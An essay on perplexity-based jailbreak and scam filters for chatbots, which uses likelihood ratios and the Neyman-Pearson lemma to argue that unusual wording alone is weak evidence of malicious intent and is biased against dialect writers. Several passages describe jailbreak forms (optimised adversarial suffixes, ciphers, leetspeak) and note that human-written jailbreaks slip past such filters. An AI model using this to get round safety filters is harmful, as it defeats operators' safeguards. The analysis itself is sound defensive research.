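# When unusual wording is evidence of malicious intent

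## What it means for unusual wording to count as evidence

Unusual wording is one of the signals that automatic filters use to detect scams, abuse and attacks on AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, assigns a probability to each word or word fragment given the words before it, and a filter can use these probabilities to compute how improbable a whole message is. This score measures how unusual the message is relative to a model of ordinary writing, but the people who run filters want to know whether the sender has malicious intent. Improbable wording is evidence of that intent only to the extent that malicious senders use it more often than other people do.

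NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* shows such a filter at work. It is a tutorial for a software library that companies use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The test message asks for a plan to steal from a charity, then turns into broken words from several languages, stray brackets and typesetting code. The user receives a one-line refusal. According to the log, the message never reached a language model behind the chatbot, so the filter alone blocked it. A question about what the bot can help with passes the filter, and the bot answers it.

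The rule that fits this case computes the perplexity of the beginning and end of any message longer than twenty words. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, so more surprising text scores higher. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the reference page for the filter, sets the limit at 1845.65. Above that, the software classes the message as an attempt to jailbreak an AI system, or get it to drop its safety rules. The charity plays no part in this, so the same gibberish after a request for a bread recipe would presumably have triggered the rule too.

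### Three claims inside one flag

The tutorial calls the stopped message malicious. Calling it that because it scored above 1845.65 requires three claims: that the text is rare, that it is an attack, and that its writer means harm.

A text's rarity is measured relative to a particular model, here GPT-2 Large, an older and fairly small language model from OpenAI. Another model could rank the same messages differently. Calling the text an attack is a claim about its purpose, that somebody wrote it to defraud or abuse a person or to subvert a system. Saying that the writer means harm is a claim about a person.

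Any of these can be true while the next is false. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Gemini models, points out that program code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity by nature, so a filter may stop them although nobody is attacking anything. And a text can be a working attack while its author is harmless, as when security staff test their own systems. (The author of NVIDIA's tutorial presumably had no designs on any charity.)

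A perplexity score is computed from the words of a text and would be the same whoever had typed them, but it is easy to treat it as evidence about the person. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested perplexity filters on ordinary instructions as well as on attacks. The filters flagged about one ordinary instruction in ten, and they concluded that this was too many for an operator to discard. They still saw a use for the score "as part of a larger moderation campaign to identify malicious users". A larger campaign may well gather evidence about its users, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the perplexity score.

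Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the same chain of inferences in the use of software that claims to detect AI-written essays: a student's prose resembles machine output, so a machine wrote it, so the student used one, so the student broke the rules. Schnell objects that none of these steps follows logically from the one before. Each needs further evidence or assumptions, and resemblance of style can help support only the early ones.

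The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates questions about the source of a trace, questions about what somebody did, and questions about the offence, which include intent. An expert may give evidence of a wound but should not infer a "wounding" in the legal sense, and the court decides guilt. By that standard, a rarity score is far from showing intent, because it describes only the trace, which here is the wording.

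### The likelihood ratio

How far does rare wording support the claim that a text is an attack? The answer needs two probabilities: how often attackers produce wording like this, and how often legitimate writers do. A legitimate writer here is anyone whose text has no hostile purpose, however odd the text looks. The likelihood ratio, or LR, divides one by the other:

LR = P(wording | attack) / P(wording | legitimate)

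The vertical bar means "given". If a kind of wording appears in 6% of attacks and 2% of legitimate texts, its likelihood ratio (LR) is 3.

The LR does its work through Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Applied to each of the two possibilities, the rule gives

P(attack | wording) = P(wording | attack) × P(attack) / P(wording)

P(legitimate | wording) = P(wording | legitimate) × P(legitimate) / P(wording)

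Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(wording), which appears in both. What remains is the rule in its odds form, where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before anyone has read the text, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. With one attack for every 99 legitimate texts, an LR of 3 moves the odds from 1:99 to 3:99. The term that cancelled, P(wording), is the overall probability of the wording among all texts. It is the term in the two formulas closest to what a rarity score is meant to estimate.

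Suppose a phrase occurs once in a million legitimate texts and also once in a million attacks. Although the phrase is extremely rare, its likelihood ratio (LR) is 1, so finding it in a text doesn't change the odds that the text is an attack. Similarly, the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance says that if an expert expects an LR of about 1 whatever the examination finds, the method may be unable to address the issue, and the expert should tell the client so.

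An LR below 1 lowers the odds of malicious intent. Suppose the strange wording appears in 2% of legitimate texts but only 0.5% of attacks, perhaps because attackers copy the bland style of a bank. The LR is then 0.25, and prior odds of 1 to 99 fall to 1 to 396, so the rare wording is evidence of innocence. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, written for American DNA laboratories, discusses a sample with LRs of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.10 against different population groups. It advises a laboratory that reports a single figure to report 0.10, because choosing the one nearest to 1 would ignore "potentially exculpatory LR values". A filter that only flags messages above a rarity threshold cannot count rarity in the writer's favour.

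There is an old dispute about whether the likelihood ratio is the whole of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes likelihoodists, statisticians who want scientists to report likelihoods and leave out prior probabilities, since priors are often unknown or personal. Bayesians measure evidence by how much it changes a probability, and some of their measures depend on the prior. Both sides agree that an observation favours a hypothesis over its negation only if it is more probable under the hypothesis, so rarity alone is not evidence. The rest of the dispute matters less for a filter than for a scientific theory, because the filter's prior is the share of attacks among messages, which somebody could estimate by checking a sample, and an operator needs it anyway to decide whether to block a message.

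### Four rates and a table of counts

Anyone who tests a filter on texts of known origin gets a table with four cells. Schnell's illustration uses 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-written, and an imaginary detector. With attacks in place of AI-written essays the arithmetic is unchanged:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack texts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate texts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
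| All texts | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all texts that are attacks (100 in 10,000, or 1%). The **detection rate**, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of attacks that the filter flags (95 in 100, or 95%). The **false positive rate**, or FPR, is the share of legitimate texts that it flags (495 in 9,900, or 5%). **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are attacks (95 in 590, or about 16%).

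For a filter that gives only a yes or a no, the LR of a flag is the detection rate divided by the FPR, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The prior odds are 100 to 9,900, which is 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, the same as the 95 to 495 in the "Flagged" column. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, a paper on recognising data unlike a model's training data, write the rule so that it yields a probability directly. With α for the base rate,

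P(attack | flag) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR))

and with α = 0.01 and LR = 19 this again comes to about 0.16. The formula also has a ceiling. A larger LR brings the probability closer to 1, but it gets there only if legitimate writers could never have produced the wording at all. Schnell makes this point about essays, and calls it audacious to assign probability zero to a human having written ordinary prose.

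Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because both relate flags to attacks. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flagged, while precision is the share of flags that were attacks. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. To help prevent it, the Forensic Science Regulator gives experts wording for their reports, which explains that if the observations are more probable under one account than another, it does not follow that this account is more likely to be true than the other.

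These definitions let us convert published figures for real filters into LRs. NVIDIA reports that its rule for beginnings and endings catches 49 of 50 (98%) machine-generated attack strings and wrongly flags 0.04% of a collection of harmless prompts. Dividing 98% by 0.04% gives an LR of about 2,450, which would be overwhelming evidence in most settings. I would not rely on it heavily for a chatbot with users all over the world.

 

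Such an operator would have three reasons for caution. First, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 strings, so the rule was bound to flag 49 of them, and new attacks might score lower. Second, all 50 strings came from one attack method. Third, NVIDIA intends the rule only for English and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code, which would increase the denominator of the fraction.

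False positives can change the LR a great deal. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested caught practically every attack of the same machine-generated kind, but the version that scores a message in short stretches also flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, which puts its LR at about 11. Both filters caught nearly every attack, yet one's LR is about two hundred times the other's. The tests used different language models, thresholds and harmless prompts, so they don't show which filter is better, but they do show that a detection rate is of little use without the FPR.

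NVIDIA's library also contains a second rule, which flags nearly the opposite kind of text. It divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so long, predictable messages are treated as suspicious. In NVIDIA's data, the median value was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts. At the default threshold, the rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks with an FPR of 7.44%, for an LR of about 4. Because the value combines length and predictability, it doesn't show how much each contributes. The library thus treats both very surprising text and long, unsurprising text as suspicious, and both rules can be right for different attacks.

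### A worked case

Real filters rarely come with all the numbers needed for the argument, so the example here uses invented ones. None of them is an estimate of any real service.

A service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. Of its legitimate writers, 95% use the majority style, which dominated the data used to build the service's filter. The other 5% use a minority style, which was scarce in that data. It could be a dialect, a second-language variety, a way of using scripts or a specialist register. "Rare wording" means wording improbable enough for the filter to flag.

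| Kind of text | Share containing rare wording |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 80% |
| Legitimate texts in the majority style | 1% |
| Legitimate texts in the minority style | 20% |

Attacks are equally frequent in both groups, and attackers in both use rare wording equally often. A writer's style therefore doesn't help predict, before the filter runs, whether the writer is attacking. The case also concerns only attack texts and doesn't specify how many of the 100 senders mean harm.

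The detection rate is 80%. The FPR across all legitimate texts is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0095 + 0.0100 = 0.0195

Rare wording appears in 80% of attacks and 1.95% of legitimate texts, so the pooled likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.0195, or about 41. This means rare wording is about 41 times as common in attacks as in legitimate messages, and a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by that amount. If the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, a flagged message is still far more likely to be innocent than not. The ratio is "pooled" because it treats all legitimate writers as one population, which makes it the right ratio for somebody who sees the flag and knows nothing about the writer's style.

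## How software measures the rarity of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying together the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text yields the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Filters usually work with a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A token that was certain to come next has a surprisal of 0, and the value grows as the probability shrinks. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a token with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) cautions that a model is "surprised" only in the sense of information theory.

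Perplexity is the base of the logarithm used to calculate surprisal, raised to the power of the average surprisal. The choice of base does not change the result.

If each word is one token, a model might give the five tokens in "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow" probabilities of 1/32, 1/16, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. For the same words in the order "Your parcel tomorrow arrive will", the probabilities might be 1/32, 1/16, 1/1024, 1/512 and 1/128.

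| String | Surprisals in bits | Total | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your parcel will arrive tomorrow | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 15 | 3 | 2³ = 8 |
| Your parcel tomorrow arrive will | 5, 4, 10, 9, 7 | 35 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 |

A perplexity of 8 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from eight equally likely tokens. The second string's perplexity is sixteen times as high, although anyone waiting for the parcel would understand it.

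### Why length matters

Total surprisal is a poor measure of rarity because it grows with every token. The scrambled string has a probability of 2⁻³⁵, or about 1 in 34 billion. A 200-token letter in prose as predictable as the first string has a total surprisal of 600 bits, so its probability is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Every long text is this improbable because its author could have written so many other things. A filter that used whole-text probability would stop the letter and pass the scrambled string. Dividing total surprisal by the number of tokens removes the effect of length. The letter then averages 3 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 8.

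However, averages over a few tokens are erratic. If the first string ended in an unusual surname with a surprisal of 12 bits instead of "tomorrow" with 2, its average would rise from 3 to 5 bits and its perplexity from 8 to 32. The same substitution in the 200-token letter would raise the average to only 3.05 bits and the perplexity to about 8.3. If surprisals varied independently from token to token, the average over five tokens would fluctuate about six times as widely as the average over 200.

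Real scores show the same instability. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2. "This film is good" scores 136.60 and "This film is bad" scores 237.38. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" in the first sentence raises its score to 1044.97.

The calculation can fail for one-word messages. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that GPT-2 returned no valid number for messages such as "hi", "yes" and "continue", presumably because a single token has no earlier tokens to predict it from. They note that such messages make sense as replies in a conversation.

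One remedy is to give the model that conversation. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), which looks for intrusions in computer logs, computes each entry's perplexity given the entries before it. Another remedy is to leave out the start of a text, where the model has little context. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), a study of essays by native and non-native writers, ignores the first 50 tokens. That suits essays, but would leave nothing to score in many chat messages. NVIDIA's rule skips messages of twenty words or fewer, which avoids the problem but offers no protection against short attacks.

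### Windowed perplexity

A long stretch of ordinary prose can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose the first 180 tokens of a message have an average surprisal of 3 bits and the last 20 have an average of 12. The average over the whole message is (180 × 3 + 20 × 12) / 200 = 3.9 bits, for a perplexity of about 15. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 8, so the gibberish less than doubles the score, and many harmless messages would score higher.

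Windowed perplexity applies the same calculation to short stretches of the message and takes the highest result as the message's score. A ten-token window that falls inside the gibberish averages 12 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 4,096. The window length is a compromise, because scores from a very short window are as erratic as those from a very short message, and a long window dilutes the gibberish again. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths against attack strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and a window of ten tokens worked best on average.

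Scoring a message by its highest window makes the score depend partly on length again. If each harmless window had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, a message of ten windows would trigger the filter about 1% of the time and a message of a hundred windows about 9.5%. A single odd surname or pasted web address may be enough to push a window over the cut-off.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) describe a method meant to avoid reacting to isolated spikes. It uses entropy, which is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. The method takes the entropy of the operator's fixed instructions to the chatbot as the normal level and keeps a running sum of how far the user's tokens exceed it. The sum resets after an isolated spike but builds up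 during a sustained rise, which they expect from a long attack string.

### Where the cut-off comes from

Software flags a text when its rarity score is above a chosen cut-off. The usual method is to score a collection of harmless texts and choose a cut-off that nearly all of them fall below. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) sets the cut-off so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The false positive rate is then 0.1% for texts like those in the collection, but it can be much higher in real traffic that differs from them. Such a high cut-off also requires a large collection, because only one text in a collection of 1,000 would lie above it.

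This calculation uses no attack data, so it can't give the detection rate. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* trains a model only on normal logs and treats an entry above the cut-off as an attack. It explicitly assumes that attacks produce logs with different vocabulary, syntax and transitions, an assumption that needs checking against actual attacks.

In the worked case, suppose an operator calibrated the filter only on majority-style messages and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile. The filter would wrongly flag 1% of majority-style messages, as the table shows. The same cut-off would wrongly flag 20% of minority-style messages, but the operator would not see this in the calibration data.

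Jain and colleagues, whose filters later work often uses as a baseline, instead set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the collection. Every AdvBench request therefore passed. The filters had to catch the same kind of request followed by a string of 20 tokens, which a program had adjusted over 500 steps until it stopped chatbots from refusing. In tests with five chat models, the windowed filter caught every attack, and the whole-text filter missed only 1% of the attacks on one model.

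The ordinary instructions came from AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots. Subtracting the published pass rates from 100% gives the share that each filter stopped:

| Model | Whole-text filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The windowed filter blocked more than six times as many instructions with Guanaco as with ChatGLM, even though the instructions and the method were the same. Using a maximum as the cut-off may add to this difference, because a single unusual request in AdvBench can set the cut-off for a model.

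Alon and Kamfonas added message length as a second feature to try to reduce false positives. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, while the attacks were long because of the string at the end. High perplexity was therefore much more suspicious in a long message than in a short one.

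They trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, on the two features. They judged it by F2, a measure that combines detection rate and precision and gives more weight to detection:

F2 = 5 × precision × detection rate / (4 × precision + detection rate)

The best cut-off based on perplexity alone was about 1,000, which the misspelt film review would have exceeded. That cut-off reached an F2 of 87.2% on the test set, while the classifier, which also used length, reached 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities like those of ordinary text. Unlike a cut-off set using harmless texts, the classifier learned from examples of attacks, and its rule about length reflects the method that generated them.

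### Counting characters per token

Calculating perplexity requires a language model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that this may need no extra computing where a chatbot already calculates token probabilities. Running a separate model does need extra computing. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a measure that takes less computing and needs only the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

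Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a large body of text, so common words become single tokens while unfamiliar strings stay split into small pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan show this with a passage of 613 characters. In English it takes 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, it takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

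Researchers encoded roughly 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including reversed text and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. Cut-offs between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, separated encoded from plain prompts with at least 99% accuracy. A sliding window of five tokens finds an encoded passage inside a normal message.

The accuracy figures warrant some caution because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the cut-offs when they already had the encoded prompts, and apparently measured accuracy on the same collection. The method detects encoding, which programmers use every day for innocent reasons. It is also far worse at separating encoded from ordinary text when the ordinary text is in Chinese or Arabic, whose characters also take many short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore use GPT-2's tokeniser to recognise such scripts first, but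 they do not address encoded text written in them.

### Rarity depends on the reference model

A perplexity cut-off set for one model cannot simply be applied to another, partly because tokenisers split texts differently. If two models give a sentence the same total surprisal of 30 bits, but one splits it into five tokens and the other into ten, the averages are 6 and 3 bits per token and the perplexities are 64 and 8. The models' probabilities also differ. The 99.9% cut-off described above, from a simple model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, is 38,276, about twenty times NVIDIA's limit for GPT-2 Large.

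A model's training data also affect its perplexity scores. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a perplexity-based detector of machine-written text, normally uses GPT-Neo, which was trained on a larger and more varied dataset than GPT-2. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised the false positive rate by 6.1 percentage points and weakened the detector most on multilingual text. Alon and Kamfonas also found high GPT-2 perplexity scores for harmless short phrases that contained foreign words, mathematics, program code or misspellings.

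In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used grammatical rules to turn Standard American English passages into versions resembling other dialects. A separate model scored each version's similarity in meaning to its original above 0.98, where 1 is identical. Perplexity nevertheless rose to 1.46 times the original for Chicano English, 3.99 times for Indian English and 4.92 times for Singaporean English. The Singaporean English increase corresponds to about 2.3 extra bits of surprisal per token. The rules may use dialect features more often than real writers do, so the gaps could be smaller in actual messages.

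Yang also compared reasoning tasks in Standard American and African American English. In 93% of pairs, the African American English version had higher average entropy, meaning the models' predictions were less certain on average. The figure was still 93% when Yang made the models process the text one character at a time. The usual way of splitting words into tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a better tokeniser alone would probably not remove the gap.

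Writing in a second language can raise or lower the score. With Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, Al Ali and colleagues found an average surprisal of 3.48 for essays by non-native writers of Czech and 3.19 for essays by native schoolchildren. These values use natural logarithms, so the corresponding perplexities are about 32 and 24. In two collections of English essays, non-native writers scored lower than native ones, at 2.50 and 2.99. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to the fact that a limited vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, while grammatical errors make it harder. They think errors have the larger effect in Czech because its words take many different endings.

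## Why rarity alone is not a likelihood ratio

Suppose an operator had a perfect model of legitimate writing, one that gave every text exactly the probability with which the service's legitimate writers produce it. Its rarity scores would be correct, but they would still supply only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio (LR). For a text x,

log₂ LR = log₂ P(x | attack) − log₂ P(x | legitimate)

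A rarity score estimates one part of the log LR, −log₂ P(x | legitimate), which is the text's surprisal among legitimate writers. The other part depends only on attackers. If every attacker adopted a new style, the LRs of many texts would change but their rarity scores would stay the same.

Two invented texts show how far apart the two measures can be:

| | Probability among legitimate writers | Probability among attackers | LR |
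|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 |
| Text B | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

Suppose text A is a botanist's note full of Latin names and text B is a stock request to pay a customs fee. Among legitimate writers, A is a thousand times rarer than B. But attackers are even less likely than legitimate writers to write A, so finding it divides the odds of an attack by ten, while finding B multiplies them by a hundred. If each text is ten tokens long, A has a perplexity of about 16 and B of about 8, so any perplexity cut-off that blocks B also blocks A.

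Rarity does limit the LR. P(x | attack) cannot exceed 1, so the LR cannot exceed 1 / P(x | legitimate). Wording that appears in half of all legitimate texts has an LR of at most 2, even if every attack contains it. In the worked case, rare wording appears in 1.95% of legitimate messages, so the LR can be at most 51. It is 41 because 80% of attacks contain such wording. If no attacks contained it, the LR would be 0, even though the wording would still appear in only 1.95% of legitimate messages.

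### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

A filter divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it passes. If S is the set of flagged texts, the false positive rate (FPR) is P(S | legitimate) and the detection rate is P(S | attack). In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which set gives the highest detection rate for a given FPR, α. It is the set of texts whose LR exceeds some cut-off k:

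S* = {x : P(x | attack) / P(x | legitimate) > k}, with k chosen so that P(S* | legitimate) = α

For any other set S with P(S | legitimate) ≤ α, the lemma guarantees that P(S | attack) ≤ P(S* | attack).

The proof compares S* with a rival S whose FPR is no higher. Texts that both filters flag make no difference, so only the disagreements count. Every text that S* alone flags has an LR above k, so together these texts are at least k times as probable among attackers as among legitimate writers. Every text that S alone flags has an LR of k or less, so together those texts are at most k times as probable among attackers. And since S has no more false positives than S*, the texts that S alone flags are no more probable among legitimate writers than the texts that S* alone flags. S* therefore catches at least as many attacks. (If no k gives exactly α, the filter can flag a random share of the texts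 that lie right at the cut-off.)

An imaginary service that allows only four messages shows how much a bad ranking can cost:

| Message | Legitimate writers | Attackers | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See you at six" | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| "Please confirm your account" | 5% | 70% | 14 |
| "The meeting was inquorate" | 3% | 1% | 0.33 |
| "xq7 zzv kpl" | 2% | 9% | 4.5 |

Suppose the operator tolerates a false positive rate of 5%. Ranking messages by rarity flags the gibberish and the inquorate meeting, and catches 10% of attacks. Ranking them by likelihood ratio flags the account message instead, and catches 70% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

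Zhang and Wischik note that ranking by LR also maximises the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR, a common summary of a detector's performance over all cut-offs. The lemma does not guarantee a high detection rate, since the overlap between attack text and legitimate text limits every filter. It also does not determine which FPR is acceptable to an operator. Finally, it assumes that the distributions of attack text and legitimate text are both known, but the attack distribution seldom is.

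### When rarity and the likelihood ratio agree

Suppose attackers were equally likely to send any text of a given length, so that P(x | attack) was a constant c. The LR would then be c / P(x | legitimate), which grows as the text becomes rarer among legitimate texts. Ranking these texts by rarity would be the same as ranking them by LR, so the lemma would apply.

Zhang and Wischik trace this constant alternative to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), an early paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs to a neural network. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, derive the same condition and argue that most work in the field adopts it implicitly. They consider the condition extremely unlikely to hold. They warn that a filter that flags low densities can perform arbitrarily badly when new data are far from evenly spread and overlap substantially with normal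 data.

For writing, the assumption means that an attacker picks each token at random, with equal probability. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so this attacker would produce the five tokens "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow" with a probability of 1/50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. With a total surprisal of 15 bits, the sentence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵ among legitimate writers, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Its LR is therefore about 10⁻¹⁹, which would be overwhelming evidence of innocence, even though a parcel scam could open with the same sentence.

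Even for gibberish, assuming that attackers type at random doesn't justify the cut-offs in use. A text of T tokens with perplexity PP has a probability of PP⁻ᵀ under the reference model and 50,000⁻ᵀ under random typing, so its LR is (PP / 50,000)ᵀ, which exceeds 1 only if the perplexity is above 50,000. NVIDIA's limit for GPT-2 Large is 1845.65, and a text just above it would point towards innocence if attackers typed at random. The limit catches NVIDIA's attack strings because NVIDIA derived it from the scores of those strings, which are information about attackers.

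Rarity and the LR also agree under a weaker condition, namely that the LR rises steadily as text becomes rarer. The rankings are then identical, and the lemma depends only on the ranking. A simple family of attackers shows when this happens. Let

P(x | attack) = P(x | legitimate)^β / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by P(x | legitimate) gives

LR = P(x | legitimate)^(β − 1) / Z

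Setting β = 0 gives random typing again. When β is between 0 and 1, attackers write like everyone else but choose improbable wording more often, and the LR still rises with rarity. At β = 1, attackers and legitimate writers are indistinguishable. Above 1, attackers keep to predictable wording more than legitimate writers do, so rarer text is stronger evidence of innocence.

Which of these is realistic depends on the attack. Ciphers and machine-generated strings come closest to a β below 1, because the programs that produce them don't favour ordinary wording. A β below 1 is much less plausible for a scammer who imitates a bank, who has a reason to choose predictable wording. The condition can fail even for machine-generated strings. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, the highest perplexities belonged to harmless prompts, so the LR rises with perplexity at first and then drops to 0 in the range that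 contains only harmless prompts.

An operator with some labelled texts can group them into bands of perplexity and, for each band, divide the share of all attacks that fall in it by the share of all legitimate texts that do. If this ratio rises from band to band, no other rule based on perplexity alone will do better than a single cut-off. Perplexity may still leave out much of the evidence in the text. A line of program code and an encoded attack can have the same perplexity but very different likelihood ratios, and no perplexity cut-off will separate them.

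### Doing without a sample of attacks

Much of the appeal of rarity is that it requires no examples of attacks. A classifier trained on labelled texts can estimate the LR, but somebody has to collect and label the attacks. Scott and Blanchard show that in principle unsorted traffic can take their place. If π is the base rate and P(x) is the probability of a text in all traffic, attacks included, then

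P(x) / P(x | legitimate) = (1 − π) + π × LR

The left-hand side compares ordinary traffic with a sample known to be clean. As long as the traffic includes some attacks, it increases with the LR, so it ranks texts in the same order. This ranking doesn't require labeled attacks or the value of π.

The signal shrinks as attacks become rarer, as Scott and Blanchard acknowledge. In the worked case, only one message in 10,000 is an attack, and rare wording appears in 1.950% of clean messages and 1.958% of all messages. In a sample of a million messages, chance alone typically moves the overall share by about 0.014 percentage points, nearly twice the 0.008-point difference the operator is looking for.

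The clean sample must also come from the same population as the traffic. If the sample left out writers with minority styles, their wording would be more common in the traffic than in the sample, and the method would rank that wording as if it were attack text.

Zhang and Wischik review another approach, which uses a stand-in for the missing distribution. The stand-in can be a model trained on a broad collection of other data, or a general-purpose compression program, whose output length roughly measures an input's complexity. They consider it an open question how to design a stand-in that works against many kinds of unfamiliar data.

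An attack filter's scores depend heavily on which text stands in for attacks. Suppose an operator divides a message's probability under a model of internet text by its probability under a model of the service's usual messages. The result is a likelihood ratio, but it measures how strongly the wording suggests that the message came from the wider internet rather than from the service's usual users. A recipe in an unfamiliar dialect could score very high.

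### Data that look more ordinary than the real thing

Zhang and Wischik also give a small example in which rarity ranks things backwards. Legitimate data come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another source has the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, ε. For continuous data like these, the counterpart of probability is density, or probability per unit of the scale. The average log density under a perfect model of the legitimate data is

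−½ log 2π − ½ for legitimate data

−½ log 2π − ½ε² for data from the other source

Here π is the geometric constant. With ε = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the average is −1.42 for the legitimate data and −0.92 for the data from the other source, which therefore look more ordinary.

Suppose benign and malicious values are both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. A rarity filter with a false positive rate of 5% would flag values more than 1.96 away from zero. It would almost never catch a malicious value, because that threshold is 19.6 malicious standard deviations from zero. The likelihood ratio of malicious to benign is highest at zero, so a filter that ranks by it would flag values within 0.063 of zero and catch about 47% of malicious values at the same false positive rate. Spam that slightly varies one bland template may behave similarly,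 because the messages all fall within a small region of very ordinary prose.

Machine-learning researchers were surprised to find this effect in images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate the density of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then scored CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not trained on, along with photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average surprisal per token. The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers only 2.389, although the model had not trained on any house numbers.

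The same thing happened when they trained a model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, with averages of 2.958 bits for the clothing and 1.833 for the digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. When they instead trained a model on house numbers, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than the house numbers.

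Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 photographs, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. They could raise an image's density by moving its pixels closer to grey. They left open whether the models were at fault. Zhang and Wischik answer that the models need not be at fault, because a correct density behaves the same way in the bell-curve example.

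Sequences can also be too predictable. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical run contains about ten tails. A long text made entirely of the most likely next words would be odd in the same way. A filter could flag both unusually low and unusually high scores, but it would still use only the distribution of legitimate text.

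### Changing the score by re-encoding the data

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raise the more basic objection that a probability density depends on the units used to record the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and a side of length x has a probability density of 2x. The density is then 1.6 for a cube with a side of 0.8 and 0.4 for one with a side of 0.2, so the small cube looks four times as rare.

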